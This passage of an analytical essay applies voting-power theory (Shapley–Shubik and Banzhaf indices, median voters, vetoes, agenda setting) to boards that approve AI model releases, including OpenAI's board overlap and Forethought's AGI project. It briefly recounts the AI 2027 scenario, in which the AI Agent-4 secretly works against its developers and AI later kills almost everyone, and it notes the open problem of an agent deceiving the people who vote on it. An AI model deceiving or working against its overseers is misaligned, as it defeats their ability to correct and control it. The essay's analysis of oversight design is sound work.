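| Each tosses a fair coin | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Each approves 90% of models, independently | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.66 |
| All approve at 90% or all at 10%, depending on the evidence | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| All approve at the same unknown rate, with every rate equally likely | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

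The last row reproduces the Shapley–Shubik index. Napel explains that the index gives a member's chance of being pivotal if all members share one approval rate, drawn at random between 0 and 1. So even the uninformative 1/*n* can be read as a probability, but only if members' votes are correlated in this way.

Real elections do not fit the coin-flip model. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004) tested one of the model's predictions in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*. If voters toss independent coins, random differences average out as the number of voters grows, so the winner's percentage margin should be inversely proportional to the square root of that number (an exponent of −0.5).

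The researchers compared margins across American states in presidential elections from 1960 to 2000 and found that they were only slightly narrower in large states, with a best-fitting exponent of −0.16. Elections to American legislatures and national elections in Europe showed a similarly weak relationship. To find out why, the researchers removed the national swing from the presidential results and shuffled congressional districts at random among the states. The best-fitting exponent then became −0.494, almost exactly what coin tossing predicts. The coin-tossing model had failed on the original results because the votes of people in the same state, region or country tend to shift together.

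This evidence comes from electorates of thousands or millions, so we can't use it to estimate how closely five experts would agree. But it undermines the idea that, knowing nothing about the voters, we should naturally assume they vote independently. As Gelman and colleagues put it, treating all voters equally does not require treating all combinations of votes as equally likely.

### What the measures are for

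Defenders of the standard measures reply that the measures were never meant to describe behaviour. Leech calls the equal probabilities a "reflection of the rights of individuals", since each member is free to vote either way. Coleman wrote that an analysis of the rules could help predict behaviour but could not do so alone. Gelman and colleagues accept that a constitution should not depend on passing political preferences, but they think a general rule should be right on average and should not ignore a pattern found in every voting system they examined.

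Garrett and Tsebelis (1996), in *An institutional critique of intergovernmentalism*, object that the measures leave out what members want. They imagine a council of seven with equal votes and a quota of five, whose members are numbered 1 to 7 from least to most in favour of European integration. There are 21 possible groups of five, and a standard index gives each member 1/7 of the voting power. But if members 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6 all prefer a proposal to the status quo, so does member 5, whose position is between those of 4 and 6. Those five therefore cannot be the only members on the winning side.

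Only three groups of five consist entirely of neighbours on the line: members 1–5, 2–6 and 3–7. Members 3, 4 and 5 belong to all three groups, members 2 and 6 to two, and members 1 and 7 to one. Garrett and Tsebelis divide each member's count by the total of 15, which gives shares of 3/15, 2/15 and 1/15. By this measure, the three central members are each three times as powerful as those at the ends, even though all seven have one vote. The members of an approval board would form a similar line if they differed mainly in how much risk they tolerate.

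Felsenthal and Machover find a flaw in this method. If the supporters must stand together on the line, so must the opponents, because each member compares the proposal with the status quo. That rules out the group 2–6, whose opponents, members 1 and 7, stand at opposite ends. With the remaining two groups, members 3, 4 and 5 each have a share of 2/10 and everyone else has 1/10. The correction reduces the inequality but does not remove it, so the objection's central point, that known preferences can make equal votes unequal in practice, still holds.

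Garrett and Tsebelis also argue, in *Why Resist the Temptation to Apply Power Indices to the European Union?* (1999), that no index can capture the strategic effects of procedure, such as who gets to make proposals. Felsenthal and Machover answer that simple voting rules can be combined to model very complicated institutions. This approach works for a chain of approvals, such as a committee vote followed by a board vote. It is less useful for measuring the power to write a motion, because the standard measures start from a motion that someone has already chosen.

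Their reply about preferences is stronger. They call the decision rule an "empty shell" and think its designers should assess it from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing who will fill the seats. Governments change, and two countries that disagree about fishing may agree on another issue.

Not knowing how members will vote does not determine which probabilities to use, however. In *More Reasons to Resist the Temptation of Power Indices in the European Union* (1999), Garrett and Tsebelis criticise treating all possible "states of the world" as equally likely, since the result depends on how one divides them up. Two ways of dividing them can treat all five members of the example board identically and still give different results. If the example board must be unanimous to approve a motion, it approves one in 32 when all 32 combinations of votes are equally likely, but one in six when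 the six possible tallies, from 0–5 to 5–0, are equally likely.

Felsenthal and Machover also distinguish between voting power as influence over whether a motion passes and voting power as a member's expected share of a prize that the winners divide. They regard the Penrose–Banzhaf measure as a measure of influence and the Shapley–Shubik index as an attempt to measure expected shares. A release decision is mostly a matter of influence, because a dangerous model would affect the members who voted against it as much as those who voted for it. The prize would matter more if a majority could divide something valuable, such as a shared project's computing time.

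*Standard Voting Power Indices Work* offers some experimental support for using the indices to measure the power that voting rules alone confer. Participants received blocks of votes and negotiated in supervised online chat rooms, a design meant to remove political forces other than vote trading. Two standard indices reflected the participants' power, while other indices and simple proportionality to votes did not. However, the experiment deliberately excluded the loyalties and convictions that members of a real board would bring to the vote.

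Felsenthal and Machover recommend using members' power under the rules as a benchmark for their actual power. On a five-member board with a quota of three, members who each independently approve nine models in ten have far less actual power than the benchmark because they approve so often. The founders could make each member's vote more likely to be decisive by requiring unanimity. But if new appointees later replaced those members, and each was independently as likely to reject a release as approve it, the same rule would pass only about one motion in 32.

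## What changes when several seats answer to one party?

In the calculations so far, each member voted independently. When one party controls several seats and the members in them always vote together, they count as one voter whose weight is the number of seats. A board with equal votes then works like a smaller board with unequal votes.

Suppose three parties share a board of seven seats, and a motion needs four votes to pass. If the parties hold three, two and two seats, any two of them can pass a motion together and none can alone, so each has a third of the power. The same is true if they hold three, three and one, so the party with one seat is as powerful as each party with three. But if one party holds four seats, it can pass or defeat any motion, and the other three votes never affect the result.

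| Seats held by the three parties | Shares of power, quota of 4 | Quota of 5 | Quota of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2 and 2 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| 3, 3 and 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| 4, 2 and 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |

These are Shapley–Shubik shares. With a 3–2–2 split and a quota of five, the largest party has a veto because the two smaller parties have only four votes between them. The three parties can join a motion in six orders. The largest completes the quota in the four orders where it joins second or third, and each smaller party does so in the one order where it joins second, after the largest. Normalised Penrose–Banzhaf shares are slightly more even, at 60%, 20% and 20%, but the largest party still has a veto.

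With the seats unchanged, raising the quota from four to five therefore doubles the largest party's share. Raising it to six, where all three parties must agree, cuts the share back to its original level.

A bloc can dominate without a majority of the seats. On a board of seven independent members with a quota of four, each member has a seventh of the power. If three of them start voting together and the other four stay independent, the bloc has three fifths of the power and each of the others has a tenth. The bloc loses only when the other four all vote against it. Those four could form their own bloc, which would have enough votes to decide every question before the board.

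### Two companies with three seats each

If two companies hold three seats each and a motion needs four votes, each company has a veto and half the power. Whenever they disagree, the default outcome applies.

Suppose the first company has finished a model and the second wants to stop it. The second company wins if a release needs four votes, but the first wins if a halt needs four votes, because its own three seats are enough to block a halt on any model it makes. The power indices give each company one half under both rules, so they don't reflect the difference that matters most to the companies.

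The deadlock ends only if a member votes against their own company's position. Suppose the first company's members all vote to approve the release, and each of the second company's three members independently has a 10% chance of joining them. The motion then passes 27% of the time. A company that can replace a wavering member before the vote can keep that figure close to zero.

The founders might add a seventh seat for an independent chair. With a quota of four votes, the chair decides whenever the companies disagree and has as much power as either of them. With a quota of five, one company and the chair have only four votes together, so a motion passes only if both companies support it, and the chair's vote never affects the result.

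### Luxembourg's vote

Luxembourg's powerless vote in the Council of the European Economic Community is probably the most famous real case, according to Petróczy.

The Treaty of Rome gave France, West Germany and Italy four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. A decision on a proposal from the European Commission needed 12 of the 17 votes. Luxembourg's vote, 6% of the total, could never change the result, because the other five countries all had even numbers of votes and their votes in favour always added up to an even number. If that number was 12 or more, the proposal passed without Luxembourg, and if it was 10 or fewer, Luxembourg's vote could raise it only to 11.

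For decisions that did not start with a Commission proposal, the treaty also required at least four countries to vote in favour. This meant Luxembourg could cast the deciding vote in one case. If France, West Germany and Italy agreed and Belgium and the Netherlands refused, the three large countries had the required 12 votes but still needed Luxembourg as the fourth country.

More votes do not always mean more power. Petróczy cites a proof by Fischer and Schotter that every weighted voting system with seven or more voters is open to a paradox in which a member loses voting weight but gains power. When the IMF amended its articles in the 1970s, 38 countries stood to get a smaller share of the votes and a larger share of the power. A party negotiating for seats on an approval board should therefore work through the possible coalitions before it accepts an offer.

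### When does appointing a director amount to controlling the vote?

A party that appoints a board member for a fixed term and cannot remove them does not control their vote, because the member may change their mind or learn something new. The party comes much closer to controlling the vote if it can dismiss the member before the next meeting. Even then, it matters who makes the decision to dismiss.

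On paper, all the directors on OpenAI's company board answer to one party, the OpenAI Foundation. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) gives the foundation's board the sole power to appoint the company's directors, along with the power to remove them. OpenAI's *Our structure* adds that the foundation can replace them "at any time".

But the company's directors also run the foundation. OpenAI Report Card, a website by critics of the company, counted 11 foundation directors in October 2026, nine of whom also sat on the company's board. The exceptions were Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, who both serve on the foundation's safety committee. If removing a company director takes a majority of the foundation's full board, or six votes, Kolter and Christiano would need four of the other nine to join them. Those four would be voting to discipline a board they sit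 on. The nine would have enough votes to remove a director without Kolter or Christiano.

Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) argues that if the directors who sit on both boards are loyal mainly to the company, the foundation's power to hire and fire is "effectively meaningless".

The overlap also weakens the requirement that both boards approve certain decisions. Under the memorandum, the company needs the foundation's written approval to change its stated mission or sell material assets. If each board decides by a majority of its members and the nine shared directors vote the same way both times, a sale that passes the company's board 6–3 already has enough votes to pass the foundation's board. Kolter and Christiano can block the sale only if the company's board approves it 5–4 and they both vote no, making the foundation's vote 5–6.

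OpenAI says the overlap is meant to help its mission and commercial success advance together and "to avoid fragmented governance". This reasoning has some merit. A foundation with entirely separate directors would know less about the company and might struggle to get its instructions followed. And because the company's directors can consider only the mission on safety and security issues, a director who sits on both boards should apply the same test on each.

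Whether directors do so is harder to establish. If the safety committee still has the five members described earlier, a majority of three also sit on the company's board. The memorandum requires directors with two roles to take annual training on their duties, but the company's chief compliance officer helps provide it. The company's board also decides which of its directors count as independent. Not For Private Gain points out that David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in 2026, run businesses that are significant customers of OpenAI.

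The two boards are therefore better treated as one party than as two, so the foundation's approval is weak evidence of a second opinion. This doesn't settle whether that party puts the mission or the company's profits first.

Shareholders appoint no directors, but according to Not For Private Gain, they too can remove them. This takes a two-thirds vote and is limited to a third of the board in any twelve months, or three directors on a board of nine. When the reorganisation closed in October 2025, the foundation held 26% of the company, Microsoft roughly 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%. At one vote per share, Microsoft and the foundation could together block any removal. If the foundation alone opposed one, about 90% of the other shares would have to support it. Shareholders could therefore remove a director they considered too cautious, but the foundation would still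 choose the replacement.

### Writing the weights into the rules

If blocs produce unequal votes anyway, a board's founders could state the weights openly, as the IMF and the World Bank do. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) finds that weighted voting makes it easier to get powerful states to join, but leaves weaker states more exposed to exploitation. The International Seabed Authority, which governs deep-sea mining, did not adopt weighted votes and failed to bring in the United States.

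Published voting weights can still mislead. Petróczy calculates that the United States has 16.49% of the votes on the IMF's Board of Governors. Its normalised Banzhaf share is 23.26% when a decision needs half of the votes, but only 2.90% when it needs 85%. Japan, China and Germany each have about a third as many votes as the United States, yet at 85% their Banzhaf shares are also 2.90%. Only the United States has a veto at that threshold, and the Banzhaf shares don't show this difference.

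Petróczy finds that voting power matches voting weight most closely when the threshold is 58% or 59%. At 58%, the United States has 16.93% of the voting power, but only 26% of all possible coalitions can pass a decision.

#### An international AGI project

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, applies weighted voting to AI. In its plan, a group of governments would jointly develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. They would agree not to train frontier models outside the project. Forethought presents the plan as work in progress and expects many details to be wrong, but the plan's numbers are specific enough to test.

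Each country's votes would depend on its ownership share. The United States would have 52%. The eight other founders (Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) would share 15%. The plan reserves 10% for countries in good standing, including those that stay outside the project but refrain from training frontier models. The remaining 23% would be for sale to other countries, companies and individuals, but only countries would get votes.

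Most decisions would need a simple majority, which the United States would have alone. Deploying a model or releasing its weights would count as a major decision and need two thirds of the votes. The United States could veto any major decision, because everyone else together would have at most 48% of the votes.

Whether the United States could also *pass* a major decision alone depends on how much of the equity carries votes. The plan does not specify whether the reserved 10% carries votes. The table assumes that the total excludes non-voting and unsold equity.

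| Equity that carries votes | Total, in percentage points | American share of votes | What the United States needs for two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders only | 67 | 78% | Nothing more |
| Founders and the reserved 10%, with companies buying the other 23% | 77 | 67.5% | Nothing more |
| Founders and countries that buy the other 23% | 90 | 58% | 8 more points |
| All of it | 100 | 52% | 14.7 more points |

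The United States would hold 52 of the 100 points. If at least 22 points carried no vote, it would reach the two-thirds threshold alone, because 52 is two thirds of the remaining 78. Selling the whole 23% to companies would remove enough votes. A sale meant to raise private money would then leave every other government with no say over deployment, unless another rule gave them one.

The plan's main text contains such a rule, since major decisions also need the agreement of two thirds of the founders. That is six of nine, so the United States would need five others, and any four founders could block a decision. Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence with the United States, could do so by voting as a bloc. So could the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which the plan includes for their role in making chips. None of these eight countries would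 have a veto alone.

If the United States already has two thirds of the votes, this rule cuts its Shapley–Shubik share from 1 to 4/9. The United States then completes a winning coalition only if at least five of the other eight founders have joined before it, which is true for four of its nine possible places in the joining order. Each of the other founders gets about 7%.

However, the draft treaty in the plan's appendix leaves out the founders' rule and requires only two thirds of the votes. If governments signed that version, the two groups of four would lose their vetoes, and in the first two rows of the table the United States could deploy a model even if every other member objected.

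The draft also requires members to get the project's approval before they train models above 10²⁷ computing operations outside the project. Its list of major decisions does not mention that approval, so a simple majority would apparently suffice. The United States could therefore decide alone whether any other member may train such a model, and it could approve its own.

Some of the plan's checks do not depend on votes. The leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that shut down the project's data centres, so one founder could stop a model that all the others had voted to run. The plan would also encrypt the model's weights and divide them among the nine founders, six of whom would be needed to unlock them. These measures address the risk that the United States, which would host half of the computing power, might seize the data centres once AGI existed.

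### Counting parties as well as votes

A *double majority* requires a motion to win two counts. In the Council of the European Union, most decisions need the support of at least 55% of the member countries, representing 65% of the population. For some decisions, the Seabed Authority's council requires the support of two thirds of its members and a majority within each of several groups of states.

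On the seven-seat board, a double majority can restore some power to the smaller parties. With a 4–2–1 split and four votes needed to pass a motion, the largest party decides everything alone. If a motion must also have the support of a majority of the parties, here two of the three, the largest party keeps a veto but needs one ally, and its share of power falls from 1 to 2/3.

The protection fails if a party can pass itself off as several. Suppose the party with four seats gave one each to two nominally independent institutes that it funds. The large party and its institutes would then be three of the five parties on paper and would still hold four of the seven seats, so they could satisfy both counts without an ally. Someone has to decide which parties are really separate, and the overlap between OpenAI's boards shows how open to dispute that decision can be.

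A second majority can also be temporary. Intelsat, the satellite organisation on which Forethought models its AGI project, required the American votes plus another 12.5% for important matters, so the United States needed at least some European support. If a matter was still undecided after 60 days, the extra requirement fell to 8.5%, which the United States could reach without any European country. The Europeans could therefore delay a decision that the United States wanted but not prevent it.

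### Giving weight to broad support

Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026), in *Resourced Authority*, take a different approach to weighting. In their model, the people whom an AI agent affects decide periodically whether it may keep running. Each person has a budget of a special currency and can spend it for or against the agent. To find each side's support, the system takes the square root of every contribution, adds the roots together and squares the total:

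Support = (√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + … + √*c*ₘ)²

If five people each contribute 4 units in favour, their support is (5 × √4)² = 100. One objector who contributes 36 units has a support of 36. The supporters win because there are more of them, even though the objector spent more than all five combined.

If everyone contributes the same amount, this rule picks the same winner as a head count. A minority that cares more can still win, but it must contribute more than it would under a plain sum. For example, if three supporters contribute 1 unit each, two objectors win if each contributes more than 2.25 units. Under a plain sum, they would each need more than 1.5.

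The full model has further safeguards. Support must reach a fixed minimum and exceed the opposition by a set margin, which is at least as large for starting an agent as for letting it continue. An outside safety limit overrides the result. If support wins, a signed licence releases a budget of computing power, and the agent stops when the budget runs out. Chandra and colleagues recognise that whoever holds the key that signs the licences has the final say.

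The model does not suit an approval board's hardest decisions. Chandra and colleagues limit it to agents whose effects can be reversed and whose results outsiders can check, and they exclude catastrophic harm. They also leave open how to stop an agent from persuading or deceiving the people who vote on it.

A party can gain power on a board that counts seats by having several members vote together, but under the square-root rule it can also gain by splitting one member's units among several people. The objector with 36 units could give 12 each to three people who follow instructions, and their support would be (3 × √12)² = 108, enough to outweigh the five supporters' 100. Chandra and colleagues assume that some other system confirms that every voter is a distinct person and prevents collusion. But confirming that three people are distinct does not show that they answer to different parties.

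## Which member decides when members tolerate different risks?

The power indices leave out what the members want. Once we know that, a single member's opinion can settle every vote.

Suppose each member of the example board approves a release only if the probability of serious harm is no higher than that member's limit. The developer accepts up to 10%, the rival 3%, the government tester 1%, the independent evaluator 0.5% and the public-interest member 0.1%. Suppose also that all five agree on how risky each model is, although real members may have different evidence.

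A model with a 0.7% risk gets votes from the developer, the rival and the tester. The quota is three, so the model passes and all three supporters are pivotal. But if a new test raised the estimate to 1.2%, only the tester would switch, and the release would fail. The board approves models with a risk of up to 1% and rejects riskier ones, just as the tester would if it decided alone.

The tester decides because its limit is the median, with two members on either side. The economist Duncan Black proved the general result in 1948. According to Vlek's *Duncan Black*, a committee adopts the median member's favourite motion if everyone's preferences are *single-peaked*, meaning that each member has a favourite point on a line and, on each side of it, likes options less the further away they are.

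The theorem also applies if the board sets a general ceiling on risk instead of judging models one by one. A ceiling of 1% beats 3% with the votes of the tester, the evaluator and the public-interest member, and it beats 0.5% with the votes of the developer, the rival and the tester. Miller (2014), in *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting*, notes that moving the other members has no effect as long as the median stays the same. The developer could raise its own limit to 50% without changing any result. A company that wanted laxer decisions would do better to try to persuade the tester to accept more risk.

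### Four votes to approve or four to halt

When the quota is above three votes, the deciding member depends on whether a project stops or proceeds by default. If it stops unless enough members vote to approve it, supporters need extra votes from the cautious members, so one of them decides. If it proceeds unless enough members vote to halt it, opponents need extra votes from the permissive members, so one of those decides.

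| Votes needed | Highest risk released if approval needs them | Highest risk released if halting needs them |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1% (tester decides) | 1% (tester decides) |
| 4 | 0.5% (evaluator decides) | 3% (rival decides) |
| 5 | 0.1% (public-interest member decides) | 10% (developer decides) |

If a model carries a 2% risk and the quota is four votes, an approval rule blocks it because only the developer and the rival would approve it. A halting rule lets it through because only three members would vote to halt it. A founder who raises the quota from three to four to make the board more careful tightens the risk limit under an approval rule but loosens it under a halting rule.

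When everyone votes on a board of *n* members, requiring *q* votes to approve a release lets any *n* + 1 − *q* members halt it. On a five-member board, requiring four approvals therefore lets any two members halt a release.

Miller shows that every quota above a simple majority creates two *pivots*, and the group cannot change a policy that lies between these two members' positions. On the example board with a quota of four, the pivots are the evaluator and the rival. If the board's risk ceiling is between 0.5% and 3%, no four members will agree to raise or lower it. With a quota of five, the board cannot change any ceiling between 0.1% and 10%.

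OpenAI's memorandum with California is unclear about whether the safety committee has a right of approval or a power to halt. If four of the committee's five members must agree, that difference could determine whether a cautious or a permissive member casts the deciding vote.

International trade law has required consensus under both defaults. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, all members had to agree before a dispute ruling took effect, so the losing country could block it, according to *Introduction*, an article on the impasse at the World Trade Organization (WTO). The WTO reversed the default. According to *Adoption and Implementation of Reports*, it adopts a ruling within 60 days unless a party appeals or the members agree by consensus to reject it, so the winning country can block a rejection. Similarly, a board that needs all five votes to halt a release lets the developer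 veto a halt to its own model.

### Vetoes and overrides

In *Pivotal Politics*, a theory of the American Congress, the political scientist Keith Krehbiel argues that the pivotal vote on a bill is often not the one that gives it a majority. It may be the vote that ends a filibuster, in which a minority of senators hold up a bill by refusing to let debate end, or the one that overrides a president's veto.

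The lecture slides *Introduction to the American Political Process* (Magazinnik, 2020) describe the steps for changing a law. The median legislator proposes a bill or leaves the law alone. The member whose vote would complete a three-fifths majority then decides whether to end debate. The president signs or vetoes the bill, and two thirds of Congress can override a veto. The members whose votes would complete the three-fifths and two-thirds majorities are called pivots, and the further apart their positions are, the more existing laws nobody can change.

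Suppose an approval board follows a similar sequence, in which a release needs three votes, a minister can veto it, and four votes can override the veto. The minister accepts a risk of up to 0.2%, and the evaluator accepts up to 0.5%. A model with a 0.8% risk passes 3–2, but the minister vetoes it and the evaluator refuses to join an override. A model with a 0.4% risk has four supporters, who override the veto. The evaluator has the deciding vote because the board's effective limit is the evaluator's 0.5%.

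A minister with a limit of 0.7% would become the pivot, because models up to 0.7% would pass without a veto and the board could not override a veto on anything riskier. A minister who accepted more than 1% would never use the veto, and the tester would decide again. The minister therefore sets the limit for releases only when the minister's own limit is between 0.5% and 1%.

*Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis, 2000) defines a *veto player* as any person or body whose agreement a change requires. Counting veto players can mislead, because a new one whose position is between those of existing ones is "absorbed", meaning it makes no difference to which changes can pass. If the example board needs unanimity to change its risk ceiling, all five members are veto players, but the developer and the public-interest member already block every change that the other three would block.

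The same reasoning applies when two bodies must both approve a release, as Anthropic's directors and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must for certain releases. If each body decides by majority and its members care only about risk, the more cautious of the two median members sets the limit. Adding a third body whose median member falls between them would require another meeting but would not reduce the risk accepted.

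Tsebelis also describes how a right-wing majority in the French parliament got around a veto by President François Mitterrand. When he refused to sign its government's decrees, the majority introduced the same measures as ordinary laws, which he could not veto. A developer can similarly get around a board that votes only on public releases by using a model internally.

### Replacing a member

If the public-interest member leaves and approval takes three votes, a successor with a limit of 1% or lower doesn't change the board's limit. A successor who accepts 2% becomes the median member and raises the board's limit to 2%. One who accepts 50% raises it only to 3%, because the rival is then the median. If approval takes four votes, a successor who accepts 0.8% raises the board's limit from 0.5% to 0.8%, though the same appointment would have no effect when three votes are enough.

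A sitting member can also change who casts the deciding vote by voting on something other than risk. If the rival opposes every release by its competitor, its effective limit is zero and the evaluator becomes the median, so the board's limit falls from 1% to 0.5%. If the public-interest member opposed all of those releases instead, the limit would stay at 1%.

Political scientists have tested this reasoning on the US Supreme Court, where nine justices have equal votes. Krehbiel's *Supreme Court Appointments as a Move-the-Median Game* (2007) modelled when an appointment changes policy and found strong support for its two distinctive predictions in about four decades of appointments. LawFuel quotes Krehbiel as estimating that roughly half of appointments would not change policy and the rest would change it only slightly.

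Cameron and Kastellec (2016), in *Are Supreme Court Nominations a Move-the-Median Game?*, examined all 46 nominations from 1937 to 2010 and found very little support for move-the-median theory's account of how presidents and senators behave. Presidents often chose nominees far more extreme than the theory predicted, and the Senate usually confirmed them. These findings are stronger evidence against the theory's account of politicians than against its claim that the median member holds the deciding vote. Cameron and Kastellec point out that a senator may care about a nominee's own views, or expect a justice who is an outlier today to become the median later.

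Other findings challenge the idea that the median member controls the result. Sandra Day O'Connor replaced Potter Stewart on the court in 1981. Cameron, Park and Beim, in *Shaping Supreme Court Policy Through Appointments*, found that O'Connor's majority opinions were more conservative than Stewart's and that neither justice's were at the court's median. If the median justice dictated every ruling, it should not matter who wrote the opinion. Peter Enns and Patrick Wohlfarth also found, according to The Monkey Cage's *The Swing Justice* (2013), that the justice who cast the deciding vote in closely divided cases was often not the median justice. A board member's general attitude to risk may likewise be a poor guide to their vote on a particular model.

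A member far from the median can also affect the outcome if the board first votes on whether to take up a case. Sasso and Judd model this for the Supreme Court and show that replacing an extreme justice with a more extreme one can reduce the range of cases the court hears. On the example board, suppose a model goes ahead unless four members vote to review it, after which three can halt it. The tester would halt a model with a 2% risk, but only three members want to review it, so it goes ahead and the board's effective limit becomes the rival's 3%.

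### The committee in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a fictional scenario about the next few years of AI, describes a close vote of this kind. An American company called OpenBrain depends on an AI system, Agent-4, for most of its research. The company's safety researchers suspect that Agent-4 is working against them. After a leak, the government expands its contract with the company to create an Oversight Committee that includes several government employees and the company's leaders.

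In the scenario AI 2027, worried researchers ask a committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4, an AI system. Others reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that a Chinese competitor is only two months behind. In one ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, and AI eventually kills almost everyone. In the other, it votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess, and the researchers find enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down.

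Only two of the ten members need to vote differently to change the result. If the members differ mainly in caution, these two are the fifth and sixth most cautious. With ten members, there is no single median member, and a tie is possible. Agent-4 was already running, so suppose its use continues unless six members vote against it. In the ending where the committee slows down, any one of the six could have reversed the decision by switching, because a 5–5 tie would have left Agent-4 in use. In the ending where the committee carries on, only four members vote against Agent-4, so one more vote would not have stopped it.

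The scenario doesn't show how the company and government members voted. If company leaders held six seats and voted together, the vote to continue would have had no swing voters. Because the scenario is fictional, it isn't evidence of how often real committees split so narrowly.

In the more cautious ending, the committee later expands to five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the president. The "full" committee must then approve changes to the document that sets the AI's goals and rules. If that means every member, at least ten people hold a veto, and the existing document stays in force until the most reluctant member agrees to change it.

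### Several issues at once

A vote on a release is rarely only about risk. Suppose a model's risk is 0.05%, low enough for all five members of the example board, but they disagree about the date, the customers and the safeguards. They consider three plans:

- Plan A releases the model now, to vetted customers, with the current safeguards.
- Plan B releases it in six weeks, to everyone, with the current safeguards.
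- Plan C releases it in three months, to everyone, with stronger safeguards.

| Member | Main concern | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Speed | A, B, C |
| Government tester | Staying ahead of foreign competitors | A, B, C |
| Rival | Delaying the developer | C, B, A |
| Evaluator | Early access for outside researchers | B, C, A |
| Public-interest member | Limiting misuse | C, A, B |

Plan A beats B 3–2, with the votes of the developer, the tester and the public-interest member. Plan B beats C 3–2, with the votes of the developer, the tester and the evaluator. But C beats A 3–2, so whichever plan the board picks, a majority prefers another.

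If the board first chooses between A and B and then puts the winner against C, C wins. If it starts with B and C, A wins, and if it starts with A and C, B wins. The order of the votes changes the result even though no member changes their mind, so whoever sets the order has power over the result.

Such cycles are hard to avoid once there are two or more issues. Miller explains the economist Charles Plott's 1967 condition for a stable majority choice. Each member's favourite plan can be drawn as a point on a graph, with the date on one axis and the strength of the safeguards on the other. If members prefer plans closer to their own point, an odd-numbered board has a stable choice when one member's point is at the centre and the others form pairs on exactly opposite sides of it. This arrangement is very unlikely to arise by chance, and a slight change in one member's views can upset it.

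McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, proved that without a stable choice, a series of majority votes can generally lead from almost any starting point to almost any other. The votes can even end at a plan that every member likes less than another available plan.

In practice, the outcome is unlikely to move that far. Feld, Grofman and Miller show in *Limits on Agenda Control* that it is much easier to move a vote towards the centre of the members' positions than away from it, so plausible sequences of votes will probably end near the middle. But this protection is weaker on a small board. In Miller's simulations, the region of instability shrinks as groups grow, but only once they have around a dozen members. With five members, the region can be large compared with the differences between the members' positions.

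A higher quota can also ensure a stable choice. Under a theorem that Miller attributes to Joseph Greenberg, a group voting on *m* issues always has at least one stable choice if the quota is more than *m*/(*m* + 1) of the members. With three issues and five members, that means more than 3.75 votes, so a quota of four is enough. *Aggregation and Social Choice* (Caplin and Nalebuff, 1991) gives conditions under which a 64% majority is enough for any number of issues, but those conditions concern how preferences are spread across a population, and five people may not satisfy them.

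However, this stability keeps whichever plan is the default in place, even though three of the five members prefer another. Every vote between plans A, B and C was 3–2, so no plan can get the four votes needed to replace the default.

The board could instead keep a quota of three and vote separately on the date, the customers and the safeguards. If each member's preference on one issue doesn't depend on the others, Black's theorem applies to each vote, and the board adopts the median position on each issue. The tester might be the median on the date and the evaluator on the safeguards, so no single member would decide the whole release. But as Miller warns, a majority may still prefer a package that changes two of the issues at once, so the result lasts only if the board's rules keep such packages from coming to a vote.

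## How much power lies in writing the proposal?

The *proposer* is the member or outsider who decides which motion the board votes on. The other members can vote the motion down, but the proposer can choose the version it likes best among those that would pass. How much power this gives the proposer depends mainly on what the others expect to happen if they reject the motion.

### Take it or leave it

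*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models officials who write a budget and put it to local voters. The voters can accept or reject the budget but can't amend it. If they reject it, spending falls back to a level the law has already fixed. The officials want to spend as much as possible, so they ask for the largest budget that a majority prefers to the fallback.

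The same reasoning applies to a release date. Suppose the government tester has the deciding vote on the example board and wants a six-month delay, while the developer writes the motion and wants no delay. The tester judges any delay by how far it is from six months, and votes yes if it is indifferent.

If rejection means a delay of 10 months, the release comes four months after the tester's favourite date. A release after two months would come four months before that date, which is no worse for the tester, so the developer proposes two months and the tester accepts. If rejection means a delay of 24 months, the release comes 18 months after the tester's favourite date. Immediate release is only six months too early, so the developer proposes that and the tester accepts.

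In general, if the tester wants a delay of *m* months and the default is a longer delay of *d* months, the shortest delay the tester will accept is 2*m* − *d* months, or zero if that is negative. If the default is already shorter than the tester wants, the developer can't get a shorter delay accepted, so the default stands. The table also shows the outcome when the public-interest member, who wants a delay of 24 months, writes the motion instead.

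| Delay if the motion fails | Delay if the developer proposes | Delay if the public-interest member proposes |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 12 months |
| 3 months | 3 months | 9 months |
| 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 10 months | 2 months | 10 months |
| 24 months | None | 24 months |

A developer that writes the motion does as well with a default delay of 24 months as with no delay. Founders who choose a severe default to make the board careful may therefore make it less careful, unless they also decide who writes the motions. The proposer has no advantage when the default is exactly what the tester wants.

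Romer and Rosenthal noticed the same problem in "zero-base" budgeting, a reform that Congress was considering in the 1970s. Government programmes would regularly have to justify their whole budgets from zero, which supporters wanted in order to eliminate waste. But if an agency writes its own budget request and most legislators would hate to see the programme disappear, the threat of a zero budget helps the agency ask for more.

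Oregon's school districts offered a way to test the model. If voters rejected a budget, a district could fall back on the amount of tax it was allowed to raise without a vote, which depended on its tax base in 1916. In many districts this fallback was zero, so a failed vote could leave the schools with no local money. Romer and Rosenthal predicted that these districts would spend more than similar districts with a generous fallback. If open competition between proposals instead produced the median voter's favourite budget, the fallback should make no difference. In 1978 they were still developing the statistical test.

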